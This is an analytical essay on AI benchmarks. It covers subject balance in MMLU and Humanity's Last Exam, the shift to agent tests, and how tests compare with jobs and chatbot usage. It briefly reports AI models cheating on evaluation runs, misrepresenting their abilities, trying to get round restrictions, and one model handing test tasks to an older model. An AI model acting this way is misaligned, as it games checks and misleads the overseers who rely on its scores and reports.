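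MMLU has more questions on the humanities and social sciences (44%) than on scientific and technical subjects (33%), so Baack and colleagues go too far in concluding that all five tests focus heavily on science and technology. Of the roughly 42,000 questions in the five tests combined, 42% are on science (including mathematics) and engineering, 19% on humanities and social sciences, 12% on business, 12% on health, 7% on law, and 3% on art and design. Mathematics alone makes up about a tenth. This combined count gives the humanities somewhat more weight than a company's table does, because it counts every question equally and MMLU is large, while the table gives each test one line whatever its size.

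MMLU, the oldest of the five tests, also has the most humanities. In MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU, the share of mathematics, science, engineering and computing rises from 33% to 48%. Its designers wanted questions that required more reasoning, and described mathematics and physics as "reasoning-focused" and history and law as "knowledge-heavy". On that view, making a test harder means adding mathematics and physics. A barrister or a historian might reply that their work is largely reasoning from incomplete evidence. None of the five papers defines the difference between knowledge and reasoning, though the MMMU and MMLU-Pro papers present their tests as measures of progress towards AGI.

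This is better evidence for anchoring than the number of mathematics contests. MMLU-Pro narrowed a broad test that a program could already mark, so convenience did not require the change. Its designers apparently made it because they thought some subjects involved more reasoning than others.

### How Humanity's Last Exam got its mathematics

By early 2025 the leading models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, which made it hard to tell them apart. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, responded by asking experts for questions that models could not answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the resulting test, which had 3,000 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries. Most contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

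The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author. Each submission went through three stages.

1. The website put the question to several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with a short written answer had to defeat all of them. A multiple-choice question could let one model through, since a model might guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions survived.
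2. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field scored each question from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements.
3. The organisers and a group of selected reviewers chose the final set from the questions that had scored well.

The exam's rules required each question to have a single, objectively correct answer, short enough for automatic marking. Reviewers had to give 0 to any question about morality. They were also told that requests to explain why something happened, or to propose a theory, were usually bad questions because nobody could mark them properly. The same rule applied to requests for a proof, so the exam also leaves out much of what mathematicians do.

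Mathematicians can work within such rules more easily than most people. Someone who studies symmetry can take a familiar kind of problem, change the size of the object, and get a question that appears nowhere online and has a whole number as its answer. A historian's hardest questions are usually about causes or interpretation, which the rules exclude. That leaves obscure facts, which must also be hard to find by searching. For example, the accepted humanities questions include translating a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone and identifying the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. Both take expertise, but of a kind that closely resembles solving a puzzle.

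The first stage removed whatever a handful of models from 2024 could already answer. This may have shifted the balance of subjects further, since a subject in which those models were strong would lose more questions than one in which they were weak. Phan and colleagues say that the exam also emphasises "world-class mathematics problems" because these test deep reasoning that applies across many academic fields. Newell, Shaw and Simon made much the same assumption about proofs and chess in 1958.

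Working out how much each of these causes contributed to the 41% for mathematics and the 9% for humanities and social science would require the number of submissions in each subject before and after each stage. The organisers made some effort to include subjects outside the sciences. They told reviewers to apply the graduate-level standard less strictly there, and they accepted difficult trivia. The 50 most common subjects include musicology, poetry, art history and classical ballet. Most of the question writers were academics rather than AI engineers, and the builders' influence came through the format and the stated emphasis.

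Some of the exam's answers were wrong. Reviewers did not have to check a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29% had answers that published research directly contradicted. If that rate held for all the chemistry, biology and medicine questions, which make up 18% of the exam, about one answer in 20 would be wrong for this reason alone. The estimate did not seem to deter builders from citing the exam. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of its appearances in 2025 announcements came after FutureHouse published the estimate.

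### Where scores on the exam stand

In January 2025 the scores ran from 3.3% for GPT-4o to 9.4% for DeepSeek-R1, which was tested only on the questions without images. The scores were low partly because the organisers had removed questions that models could answer. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of the year. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 74.2% for the model of that name. Not all of the gain comes from better models, because Fable 5.2 could use tools and the January 2025 models could not.

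A model that scores higher than another on Humanity's Last Exam may score lower in mathematics. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists a score of 97.6% for Astra on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, Astra scores 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%. A company could make either model look clearly better by reporting only one of the two tests.

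Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would demonstrate expert performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently or had reached AGI. This is a more modest claim than the exam's name suggests.

### The move towards agent tasks

Baack and colleagues found that as 2025 went on, AI companies' announcements featured tests of mathematics, coding, and reasoning and knowledge less often, and tests of agents more often. Agent tests ask a model, for example, to plan a series of steps or to combine several software tools. All 12 planning benchmarks dated from 2025.

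The researchers also compared benchmarks by year of publication. The builders used 14 mathematics benchmarks from 2024 and eight from 2025, and nine coding benchmarks from 2024 and seven from 2025. This comparison is weaker evidence, because builders had only a few weeks to include a test published in November 2025 in an announcement. Coding tests also remained in use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the model scored 55.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software development test, almost five points above the previous model.

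Announcements from late 2026 suggest that the change has continued. Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 has 14 tests, and only one of them, Humanity's Last Exam, was among the 15 favourites of 2025. None is a mathematics contest. Two tests cover coding and two cover cybersecurity. The others include business workflows, office work, freelance projects, scientific research, web searches, operating a computer through its screen and controls, protein design and a simulated robot.

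OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra are longer, with about 40 rows in nine groups. Computer use and professional work come first, ahead of coding. AIME, MMLU and SWE-bench Verified no longer appear, and only GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam remain from the 15 favourites. Four rows cover biology, medicinal chemistry and health. Six cover alignment, such as whether the model misrepresents its own abilities or tries to get round a restriction. The alignment rows are also new, since Baack and colleagues found no benchmarks on safety or bias in the 2025 announcements.

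Two companies are a small sample, and both had commercial reasons to choose these tests. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 for "your hardest technical work" and recommends a different model for most everyday tasks, so a technical set of tests suits the product. The opening of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is even more technical than the tests. Its examples are software migrations, electronic devices, the physics of black holes, robotics and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

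The newer tables are no easier to compare than the old ones. Three of the scores in the Fable 5.2 column belong to Mythos 5.2, a version with fewer safeguards that only approved organisations can use. On one of the cybersecurity tests, each company's models faced different tasks. Safeguards also complicate outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the earlier Claude Fable 5, reports that the model handed over roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, mostly science questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The published score therefore combined the results of two models.

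Neither company's tables have a row for teaching, history or the quality of prose. The one musical test in OpenAI's tables measures how accurately a model transcribes printed sheet music for string quartets. The highlights OpenAI chose were more traditional than its tables. The announcement's opening paragraph gives three scores, for advanced mathematics, abstract puzzles and breaking into software. The Next Web (2026), reporting the launch, picked out the puzzles, the mathematics and a coding test.

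## How do the tests compare with people's work and with their use of AI?

Researchers have compared the tests with the jobs people do and with the requests people send to AI systems, to see whether the tests match what people need. The two comparisons give different results, because computing accounts for few jobs but a large share of the requests to at least some models.

### Sorting agent tasks by occupation

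The largest comparison with jobs is *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), which covers 43 benchmarks for agents, with 72,342 tasks in total. In each benchmark, the agent acts in a setting such as a web browser or a desktop, and at least some of the tasks resemble real work. Eight benchmarks test software engineering, eight test scientific research, eleven test the use of websites and phone apps, and nine test general office and computer work. The other seven cover looking things up, planning, social situations and physical tasks.

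The team took its lists of work from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The list of domains starts with 23 job families, such as management and legal work. Each family divides into occupations, and each occupation into tasks. Business and financial operations, for example, includes accountants, who "prepare adjusting journal entries". The list of skills has 41 activities common to many occupations, such as getting information or working with computers. O\*NET groups them into information input, mental processes, interacting with others, and work output.

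To sort the tasks, the team gave GPT-5 each task's written instruction and the full lists, and asked it to pick every entry that applied. In one task, the agent must review how a company has categorised its expenses. This falls under both business and financial operations and office and administrative support, and it needs several skills. GPT-5 found a valid domain for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%.

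Sorting all 72,342 tasks would have been expensive and added little information, because many benchmarks repeat one kind of task with small changes. The team instead drew tasks from each large benchmark in batches of five and stopped once new batches added almost no new domains or skills. This left 10,288 tasks. To check the stopping rule, they shuffled each sample 500 times and reapplied the rule each time. Sampling stopped after an average of eight tasks for TravelPlanner, a benchmark of 1,000 trip-planning tasks, but always continued through all 232 tasks for TerminalBench, in which agents work by typing commands.

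Sampling also changed the balance between benchmarks. ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop together account for 68% of the original tasks but only 14% of the sample. The study's percentages are therefore closer to an average across benchmarks than to shares of all 72,342 tasks.

People then checked some of GPT-5's answers. In the main account, two people reviewed 90 randomly chosen tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. An appendix describes a larger check, in which three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of domains and 93% of skills. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the two accounts differ. Either check is enough to support the overall pattern, but 90 tasks are too few to test GPT-5's accuracy on rare categories, because a random sample of that size would include an average of about 0.5 legal tasks.

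### Where the tasks fall

Wang and colleagues count 19,179 examples after sorting, nearly twice the number they sampled, apparently because they count a task with two domains once under each. In their chart, which The Decoder reproduces, 8,622 of the 19,179, or 45%, are for computing and mathematics. They put this job family at 7.6% of US employment. Office and administrative support has 3,186, or 17%, according to *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

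Several job families get very few tests even though people in them work mainly on computers. The team identified computer work by having a language model mark each O\*NET task as digital or physical.

| Job family | Digital share of work | Share of test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The management figure is uncertain because the DeepLearning.AI article gives 676 labels for management, which would be 3.5%. Even 3.5% is small for a family with 11 million workers.

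Only about 60 of the tasks are legal. If someone pooled them into a single test, the score of a model that got half of them right would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so a law firm can learn very little from the whole collection. A company that wants help with office work at least has plenty of tasks to look at, and the margin for those would be under two points.

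Tests in the less common fields also tend to be shorter. Wang and colleagues measured a task's complexity by counting the meaningful steps in records of agents at work. Filling in a PDF form with calculated tax credits has 12 steps, and implementing a learning algorithm has 14. Most tasks outside computing, business and office work had six steps or fewer. Only 8.5% of tasks involve more than three domains, and 27% need just one skill.

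The benchmarks cover skills as unevenly as domains. According to The Decoder, working with computers has 6,840 labels, while guiding and motivating subordinates has none. Wang and colleagues found minimal coverage of O\*NET's whole "interacting with others" group, although two of the 43 benchmarks, Sotopia and STSS, are about social situations.

They write that the two most heavily tested skills, getting information and working with computers, account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. They calculated these shares by dividing employment among all 41 skills according to how important O\*NET rates each skill in each job. If every skill were equally important, each would get 2.4%, so working with computers is about average and getting information is above average. The tests do neglect many other skills, but these figures do not show that the tested ones matter to only a few workers.

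### Do the tests ignore 92% of the labour market?

The Decoder's headline overstates the gap when it says that agent benchmarks ignore 92% of the US labour market. That figure covers all employment outside computing, which accounts for 7.6%, but more than half of the labels also fall outside computing. The research team's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, says only that 92.4% of employment "lies elsewhere".

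Together, the benchmarks include tests for 56.5% of the domains and 85.4% of the skills. Every domain percentage in the study is a multiple of one twenty-third, so 56.5% evidently means 13 of the 23 job families, and 85.4% is 35 of the 41 skills. Ten job families therefore appear to have no tests in this collection. One news report, heise online's *AI agents developed past the job market*, included both percentages, though it also said that agents face programming tasks "almost exclusively".

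A job family counts as covered if even one task falls into it, so coverage is a generous measure. The study used only nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, yet they cover five job families. Legal work, with about 60 tasks, counts as covered just as computing does. The broadest benchmark is GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, whose 220 tasks cover 11 job families and 24 skills. The 2,294 software repairs in the full SWE-bench cover three job families and seven skills.

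Coverage also depends on how loosely researchers match tests to work. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matches 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 O\*NET activities. It lists tests for 24 of them and none for the other 17, which are physical or managerial. It lists 21 benchmarks for assisting and caring for others, but 14 of these are versions or relatives of the academic exams MMLU and MMMU, including two French versions of MMLU. A high score on such an exam is very weak evidence that a model can care for anyone. Developing objectives and strategies has only two benchmarks, one of which is a bar exam.

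### Is employment the right yardstick?

Sources disagree about the size of the computing workforce. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) puts computing and mathematics at 4% of US employment, not 7.6%. Wang's chart shows 5.2 million workers in this group and 11 million in management. If management is 7% of employment, as Anthropic reports, then 5.2 million workers would be a little over 3%. Wang and colleagues may have counted only the digital part of each job, which would increase computing's share, but they do not say so. At 4%, computing's share of the labels is more than ten times its share of jobs, instead of about six times.

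The tests' emphasis on computing over office work looks less extreme when fields are compared by total pay rather than number of workers, but their neglect of management looks worse. The DeepLearning.AI article puts total annual pay at $564 billion for computing workers, $870 billion for office and administrative workers and $1,326 billion for managers. Computing has less than a third as many workers as office support but nearly two-thirds of the pay. Wang and colleagues calculated these totals by multiplying median salaries by the number of workers, so the totals show what people earn now, not how much value an AI system could add.

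To measure general ability, a test suite needs enough tasks in each field for a reliable score, and that number does not grow with the number of workers. The suite therefore doesn't have to match how people's work or their use of AI is distributed. Office support employs more than three times as many people as computing, but it does not need three times as many test questions. By this standard, the problem is that legal work has only about 60 labels, rather than that computing has 8,622.

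Employment is also a poor guide to what should be tested when software cannot do the job. Wang and colleagues included two benchmarks of physical work, but found that most robotics benchmarks test basic movements such as grasping or pushing rather than whole occupational tasks. They advise caution about their results for physical jobs. The gaps in management and law are more meaningful because much of that work is already done on a computer.

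Even when a task is done on a screen, people may not want to hand it over to AI. Anthropic linked its usage data to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users and found that managers were 23% of the respondents, while management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers apparently use Claude for other parts of their jobs, such as writing or analysis. Many respondents, especially the more experienced ones, named judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks. They might delegate more if AI were better at managing, in which case the low figure is a reason to test AI on management.

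### Whose work is a piece of software?

The 45% figure also depends on what counts as computing. For example, Wang and colleagues note that one person might file a task to build a music recommendation system under media and another might file it under computing. Such disagreements were most common in ColBench, the largest of the benchmarks, and GAIA, a test for general assistants, because their instructions often leave the setting unclear.

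Much of the 45% is probably not programming. The eight software benchmarks supplied about 2,570 of the sampled tasks, and the eight science benchmarks supplied about 1,200. Even if GPT-5 gave each of these tasks exactly one computing label, more than half of the 8,622 computing labels would have to come from other benchmarks, most of which test the use of websites, apps and office programs. Many of those tasks probably got a computing label because they involve a computer, along with another label for their purpose.

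If an agent writes a short program to reconcile a firm's accounts, a researcher can classify the task as accounting, because of its purpose, or as computing, because of its method. There is no neutral rule for choosing between them, and classifying by purpose makes the tests look broader. O\*NET does not help much, since its description of programmers' work includes writing software for other trades, such as programs that track inventory.

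These cases will become more common as people outside software start using programming agents. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its agent, Claude Code, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct complex technical work. An accountant who does so is using a programming tool to do accounting. The DeepLearning.AI article defends the current tests with a similar argument, calling software engineering an "incubator" for AI agents in other kinds of work. Wang and colleagues accept that skill at software could speed up work in other fields, but point out that general programming tests miss much of what is particular to each trade.

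### Six everyday uses

Lists of occupations describe what employers pay people to do, which may differ from what people ask AI to do. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of how far AI can help in different occupations, notes this problem in tests built around jobs. Such tests can check success more thoroughly than usage records can, but their hand-crafted tasks may not match real use.

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, started instead from how people use AI. Their first source was a survey of more than 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. The economists who ran it had identified job tasks that ChatGPT could help a worker finish in half the time. Miller and Tang each grouped these tasks by the kind of help involved, then discussed the groupings until they agreed on six capabilities.

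Miller and Tang tested the six capabilities against data from Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* matched over four million Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks. The 100 most frequent tasks accounted for just over half of all use. Miller and Tang assigned each of these tasks to one or more capabilities and wrote an example request for every pairing, to check that someone might plausibly ask for it. They then looked for benchmarks that tested each capability realistically.

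| Capability | Share of use in the top 100 tasks | Best-fitting tests in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generation (drafting and ideas) | 25.5% | LMArena's creative-writing section; WritingBench |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
| Summarisation | 16.6% | MRCR; FACTS Grounding |
| Data structuring | 4.0% | None |

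The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can require several capabilities. Data structuring includes converting a reference list from one citation style to another. The benchmarks in AI companies' own reports covered only technical assistance, information retrieval and summarisation. Miller and Tang found the two writing tests through a wider search.

They judged benchmarks by coherence (whether the questions resemble things people really ask), accuracy, clarity, relevance and efficiency (the time or effort a user saves). They preferred WebDev Arena for technical assistance because its visitors make open-ended requests, such as building a chess game, and vote on the results. HumanEval, by contrast, asks for small Python functions. SimpleQA did well because it asks for short answers instead of offering multiple choices. Almost none of the tests measured efficiency.

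Some of the tests match their tasks only loosely. MRCR, Miller and Tang's first choice for summarisation, checks whether a model can find particular passages hidden in a long text. That is useful for summarising, but a model could do it well and still leave out the main point. When they compared models in May 2025, Miller and Tang instead used scores from FACTS Grounding, which measures whether an answer agrees with the source document.

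The most striking gap, in reviewing work, is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Many people ask AI to comment on an email or an essay, and Miller and Tang found no widely used test of this. But they also count correcting errors in existing software as reviewing work, and SWE-bench tests that. Software tasks are so common in the Claude data that they may account for much of the 58.9%. A separate figure for reviewing prose would have been more useful.

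Technical assistance was the most common capability, and it is also the one AI companies test most. This weakens the simplest complaint against builders, that they test programming while people use AI for something else. But Miller and Tang say the number of requests may be misleading. In a survey they cite, 88% of employees who used AI at work were in non-technical jobs. They suggest that developers send many requests in a row as they refine a program, while other people send fewer and more varied ones.

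If the 12% in technical jobs sent all the requests for technical assistance, each of them would be sending about 14 times as many requests as a person in another job. This is only a rough illustration, because the two figures describe different populations and people in other jobs also ask for technical help. But it shows how counting requests and counting people could lead to opposite conclusions about what a typical user needs.

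Tests can also miss what users want within a single subject. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with questions that people asked chatbots and questions they asked each other on Reddit. The benchmarks concentrated on science and looking up facts. People wanted a broader range of knowledge that they could apply, with structured explanations, and they wanted much the same things from chatbots as from other people. Reddit users aren't typical of everyone, but the study suggests that adding new subjects would not be enough to fix the mismatch if the questions still asked for facts.

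### What people ask chatbots

The companies that run the most popular chatbots have the best records of how people use them. David Deming, an economist and dean of Harvard College, wrote a large study of ChatGPT with economists at OpenAI. He told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that people's use of it was "more wholesome and practical than I expected". They generally did not seem to be handing over entire school or work assignments. Deming added that the results were not good news for anyone predicting huge productivity gains.

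*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed Google's records of 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026 and found that only 14% of conversational use was for work. People asked about government services and civic duties almost 20 times as often as the time they spend on them would suggest. They also asked disproportionately often about legal matters, finance and education. Comparing tests with jobs cannot show whether the tests cover these uses, because personal tasks such as filling in one's own benefit claim are not part of any occupation.

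Within the 14%, computing, business and finance, and arts and media were among the job families most over-represented relative to US employment. The detailed occupations with the largest excess included software developers, financial analysts and market researchers. Google's data, like Anthropic's, therefore gives builders some reason to test software more heavily than its share of jobs would justify. It also gives them reason to test financial analysis.

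People also used Gemini differently from how most agent tests use a model. For non-routine mental work, such as design or forming hypotheses, people tried to have the AI complete the whole task in fewer than 10% of conversations. They more often wanted a partial draft, comments on something they had written, ideas or information. Agent benchmarks typically give the instruction once and score the finished result, so they don't measure how well a model responds when the user changes their mind halfway through.

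Anthropic's June report covers Claude's ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent product for general work. About a third of conversations produced explanations, guidance or other conversational answers, and another third produced written work such as reports and presentations. Code and other technical output made up about a sixth. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average.

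### Why chat and paid programmatic use look different

Programming has a much larger share in other counts of Claude's use. In February 2026, coding was still the top use on the Claude website, at 35%, according to The Decoder's account of Anthropic's March report. In the June report, computing and mathematics made up roughly 30% of Claude's use. The highest figure comes from an Anthropic analysis of agents that developers run through its API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Software development accounted for nearly half of these agents' tool calls, according to The Decoder's article on Wang's study.

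| What Anthropic counted | Share for software or computing |
|---|---|
| Outputs of chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | About 17% |
| Claude use generally, spring 2026 | Roughly 30% |
| Conversations on the Claude website, February 2026 | 35% |
| Tool calls by agents using the public API | Nearly 50% |

Part of the spread comes from what each count includes. A person who asks how a database works is doing a computing task, but the output is an explanation, so the conversation counts as computing in a tally of tasks but not in a tally of outputs. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or opening a file. A programming agent may make dozens of them for one request, so counting tool calls gives extra weight to tasks with many steps. A tally by computing power would also differ from a tally by conversation. Anthropic found that, in work-related chats, building an app used more than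 three times as much text processing as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as much, so one app counts for about 15 explanations.

Programmers have also been moving from chat to dedicated tools. Between August 2025 and February 2026, computing's share of use rose by 14% in the API and fell by 18% on the Claude website, PPC Land reported. Claude Code accounted for a growing part of the API use. Many casual users also joined, some of them after Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl, and personal use of the website rose from 35% to 42%. Much of the programming had moved off the website, so the decline there doesn't mean that people were losing interest in programming with AI.

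People also delegate more in the dedicated tools. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. Tests in which an agent gets one instruction and no further input are therefore fairly realistic for Claude Code but a poor match for chat.

Iscenko and colleagues warn that Google's figures, by contrast, probably understate professional use. They could not classify paid API use, which includes much of what businesses do with Gemini, and they left out several other Google products. Their 14% figure for work therefore covers mostly free, conversational products and should not be applied to all use of AI.

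Few outsiders can check these numbers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of laboratories hold most of the data on real use, and that their published analyses often address questions they chose themselves. The public collections of conversations available to other researchers lean towards casual use. Early in 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude's use, although its staff still collected the data.

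The tests and the usage records look rather similar, at least for agents. Computing has 45% of the labels in Wang's study, and software development has nearly half of the API tool calls. A builder could fairly cite this in defence of the current tests, but use depends partly on what companies have already tested and improved. Miller and Tang suspect a feedback loop in which heavy use by programmers shapes the tests, though they say confirming this would take another study. If a law firm tries an agent and gives up because it is unreliable, the firm's work will be almost absent from the usage records, and customer demand for help with legal work will look low.

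## Why do builders choose the tasks they choose?

Engineers may test models on code and mathematics because they know and admire those subjects. They may also do so because a program can mark the answers, because programmers pay for good coding models, or because they want AI to speed up their own research. Safety evaluators test many of the same skills because they want a warning if AI research does speed up. Several of these motives probably operate at once in any company, and it is hard to tell from a table of scores which ones led to it. But different motives would lead engineers to choose different tasks outside code and mathematics. Bookkeeping, for example, is easy to mark but unfamiliar to most engineers, so they would be more likely to test it if they chose tasks for ease of marking than if they chose subjects they knew.

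### What engineers know and admire

Irpan asks whether his own field focused on code "because it was the best thing to do" or because code seemed the most approachable. He leaves the question open, but points out that people who write code can tell which models are good at it. An engineer who uses a model all day notices when its programs get worse, but probably wouldn't notice if its lesson plans did.

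Irpan also quotes the historian Dan Cohen, who found only 16 history questions among the 3,000 in Humanity's Last Exam. He accepts that training on mathematics, code and science has improved reasoning elsewhere, but doubts that this was the only way to improve it. Researchers could have asked historians what makes a claim true, or philosophers how to build a rigorous argument in ordinary language. Instead, he writes, they "define truth-seeking as passing unit tests", which are small programs that check whether other code works.

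Irpan's best evidence of a blind spot is the story of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. He quotes an article by Mike Seymour, which reports that a group of film-makers called Shy Kids were almost shocked at how much their request for camera movements surprised OpenAI. A team that had considered camera movements and postponed them as too expensive would not have been surprised. Even after OpenAI improved the model, one of the film-makers guessed that asking for a pan would work about six times in ten. The gap was in Sora's training data rather than in a benchmark, so the story illustrates how such oversights happen but not how often they affect tests.

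Jason Wei, who created the benchmark MGSM while at Google, thinks researchers' backgrounds influence which tests they choose. In *Successful language model evals*, Wei writes that a group of people with doctorates will probably care about mathematics, code and physics, while engineers from software or product work often prefer rankings based on users' votes. He once made a benchmark of histopathology images, which show tissue under a microscope. It got only 40 citations and no attention outside medical image analysis. This didn't surprise him, because he thinks a test's subject decides how many people care about it. He advises anyone who wants a test to be widely used to win over managers, who will then ask their staff to run it.

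Wei also says that AI researchers will not care deeply about a test unless its task is "meaningful". He gives recommending films and closing brackets correctly as examples of tasks that were not, because doing well on them supported no substantive conclusion about a model's intelligence. He says successful tests often measure things "central to intelligence", such as language understanding, exam problems and mathematics. People who want film recommendations might rank these tasks differently.

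### Answers that a program can mark

Most of Wei's other criteria are practical. A good benchmark has at least 1,000 examples, so that scores don't fluctuate by chance. It gives a single number, takes little work to run and almost never marks an answer wrongly. He thinks people used HELM, a test suite, less because its first version had far too many metrics, and that BIG-bench did not catch on because it was so hard to run. Both suites were meant to be broad, and these criteria count against any broad test.

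Wei's account also helps explain why some everyday uses disappeared from the tests. Models got good at summarising and translating faster than researchers could devise good tests, so researchers stopped measuring those tasks. When models got good at school mathematics, researchers tested them on harder problems instead. This may be because a harder mathematics problem still has a short correct answer, while a harder summarising task does not. Researchers may also have cared more about mathematics.

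Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, later turned ease of checking into a general rule. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in moments, but a claim that some new diet is healthy might take years to check. According to what he calls verifier's law, the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties help:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
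2. Checking an answer takes a few seconds.
3. A computer can check many answers at once.
4. The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the answer.
5. The check can rank answers, instead of only passing or failing them.

Virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years, Wei says, have all of these properties except the ranking.

People can often make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. A contest problem becomes easy to mark once someone has written down the answer, and so does bookkeeping. If a model records a shop's purchase of a laptop as stationery, the books still balance, so a check on the totals would miss the mistake. A program could catch it by comparing each entry with an accountant's list of correct entries. The accountant prepares the list once, and the program can then use it to mark any number of models.

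Preparing tasks is expensive even in software. In *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, Heiner (2026) imagines a coding benchmark of 1,000 tasks that each need 60 hours of an engineer's time. At $250 an hour, the benchmark would cost $15 million, plus $5 million a year to replace the third of the tasks that models master. Heiner works for Surge, which sells data made by experts, so he has an interest in persuading people that good tasks need expensive experts.

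Automatic marking saves money every time someone tests a model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, runs each task in its main suite six times, or about 1,000 runs per model, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If an expert on Heiner's rate of $250 an hour needed an hour to mark each run, marking one model would cost $250,000 and take that person half a year. METR scores the runs with programs instead, but its staff still need at least a week or two per model, partly because they have to look for runs in which the model cheated.

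Ease of marking best explains IF-Eval, one of the 15 favourite tests of 2025. It tests whether models follow instructions such as avoiding commas altogether. Hardly anyone needs this, and engineers don't do it as a hobby, but a program can check it instantly. Heiner describes one prompt that required a story containing the letter I no more than once. The checker counted the letter but did not test whether the answer was a story.

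### How marking becomes training

Companies can use the same checkers to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If a model writes 100 versions of a program and eight pass the tests, training can favour whatever those eight have in common without anyone having to explain what was good about them. To train a model on letters of condolence this way, a company would need people or another model to judge all 100 letters, and the judges might disagree.

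In a note published by METR (2026), one of its researchers explains that anything a program can grade can also become a training task. Test makers who don't want to overestimate how models perform in the real world therefore have the hard job of writing more realistic tasks than AI companies write for training.

Models therefore improve fastest at the skills that are easiest to test, which would strengthen the feedback loop between tests and use that Miller and Tang suspect. This can happen even if nobody favours engineers' subjects, as long as those subjects supplied the first checkable tasks. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner asks in which fields besides mathematics and coding a computer can grade answers to hard problems. If the difficulty of checking answers limits the tests, they should spread to any field where someone finds a way to check answers.

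### What coding customers pay for

Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. That total covers all customers, but programmers probably account for a large part of it, given how much they use Anthropic's API.

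*拆解Anthropic*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes how Anthropic turns customers' complaints into tests and training targets. After Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, users often complained that it was bad at following instructions. Dianne Penn, the company's first technical product manager, and her team read records of failed attempts that customers had agreed to share. About 80% of these early complaints were caused by faulty JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, in which one missing bracket was enough for the receiving software to reject an answer.

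It is very easy to check whether JSON is valid, and the people who need valid JSON are mostly building software. The episode is good evidence that a company tests for what its customers need, but it doesn't show how quickly a company does this for customers whose work engineers do not understand.

Money explains the original choice of code less well. Wei believes that many people became interested in language models for programming only after the success of Codex and GitHub Copilot, two early coding products. OpenAI had already invested heavily in code by then, though it may have foreseen the demand. Money also doesn't easily explain the neglect of management. US managers together earn more than twice as much as computing workers, so a company would want to sell to managers if it thought its models could do the work.

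Buyers also seem to get little from public benchmarks. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks or decided against them. Academics generally found them adequate for tracking research progress. People in product development and policy often did not find them good enough for real decisions, and some wrote their own tests. A low score could rule a model out, but a high score did not guarantee its deployment. Nineteen interviews can't establish how common these views are. Still, if companies chose public tests mainly to win customers, we might expect customers to find them more useful, unless good scores can help sell a model even when they don't help customers choose one.

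### AI that speeds up AI research

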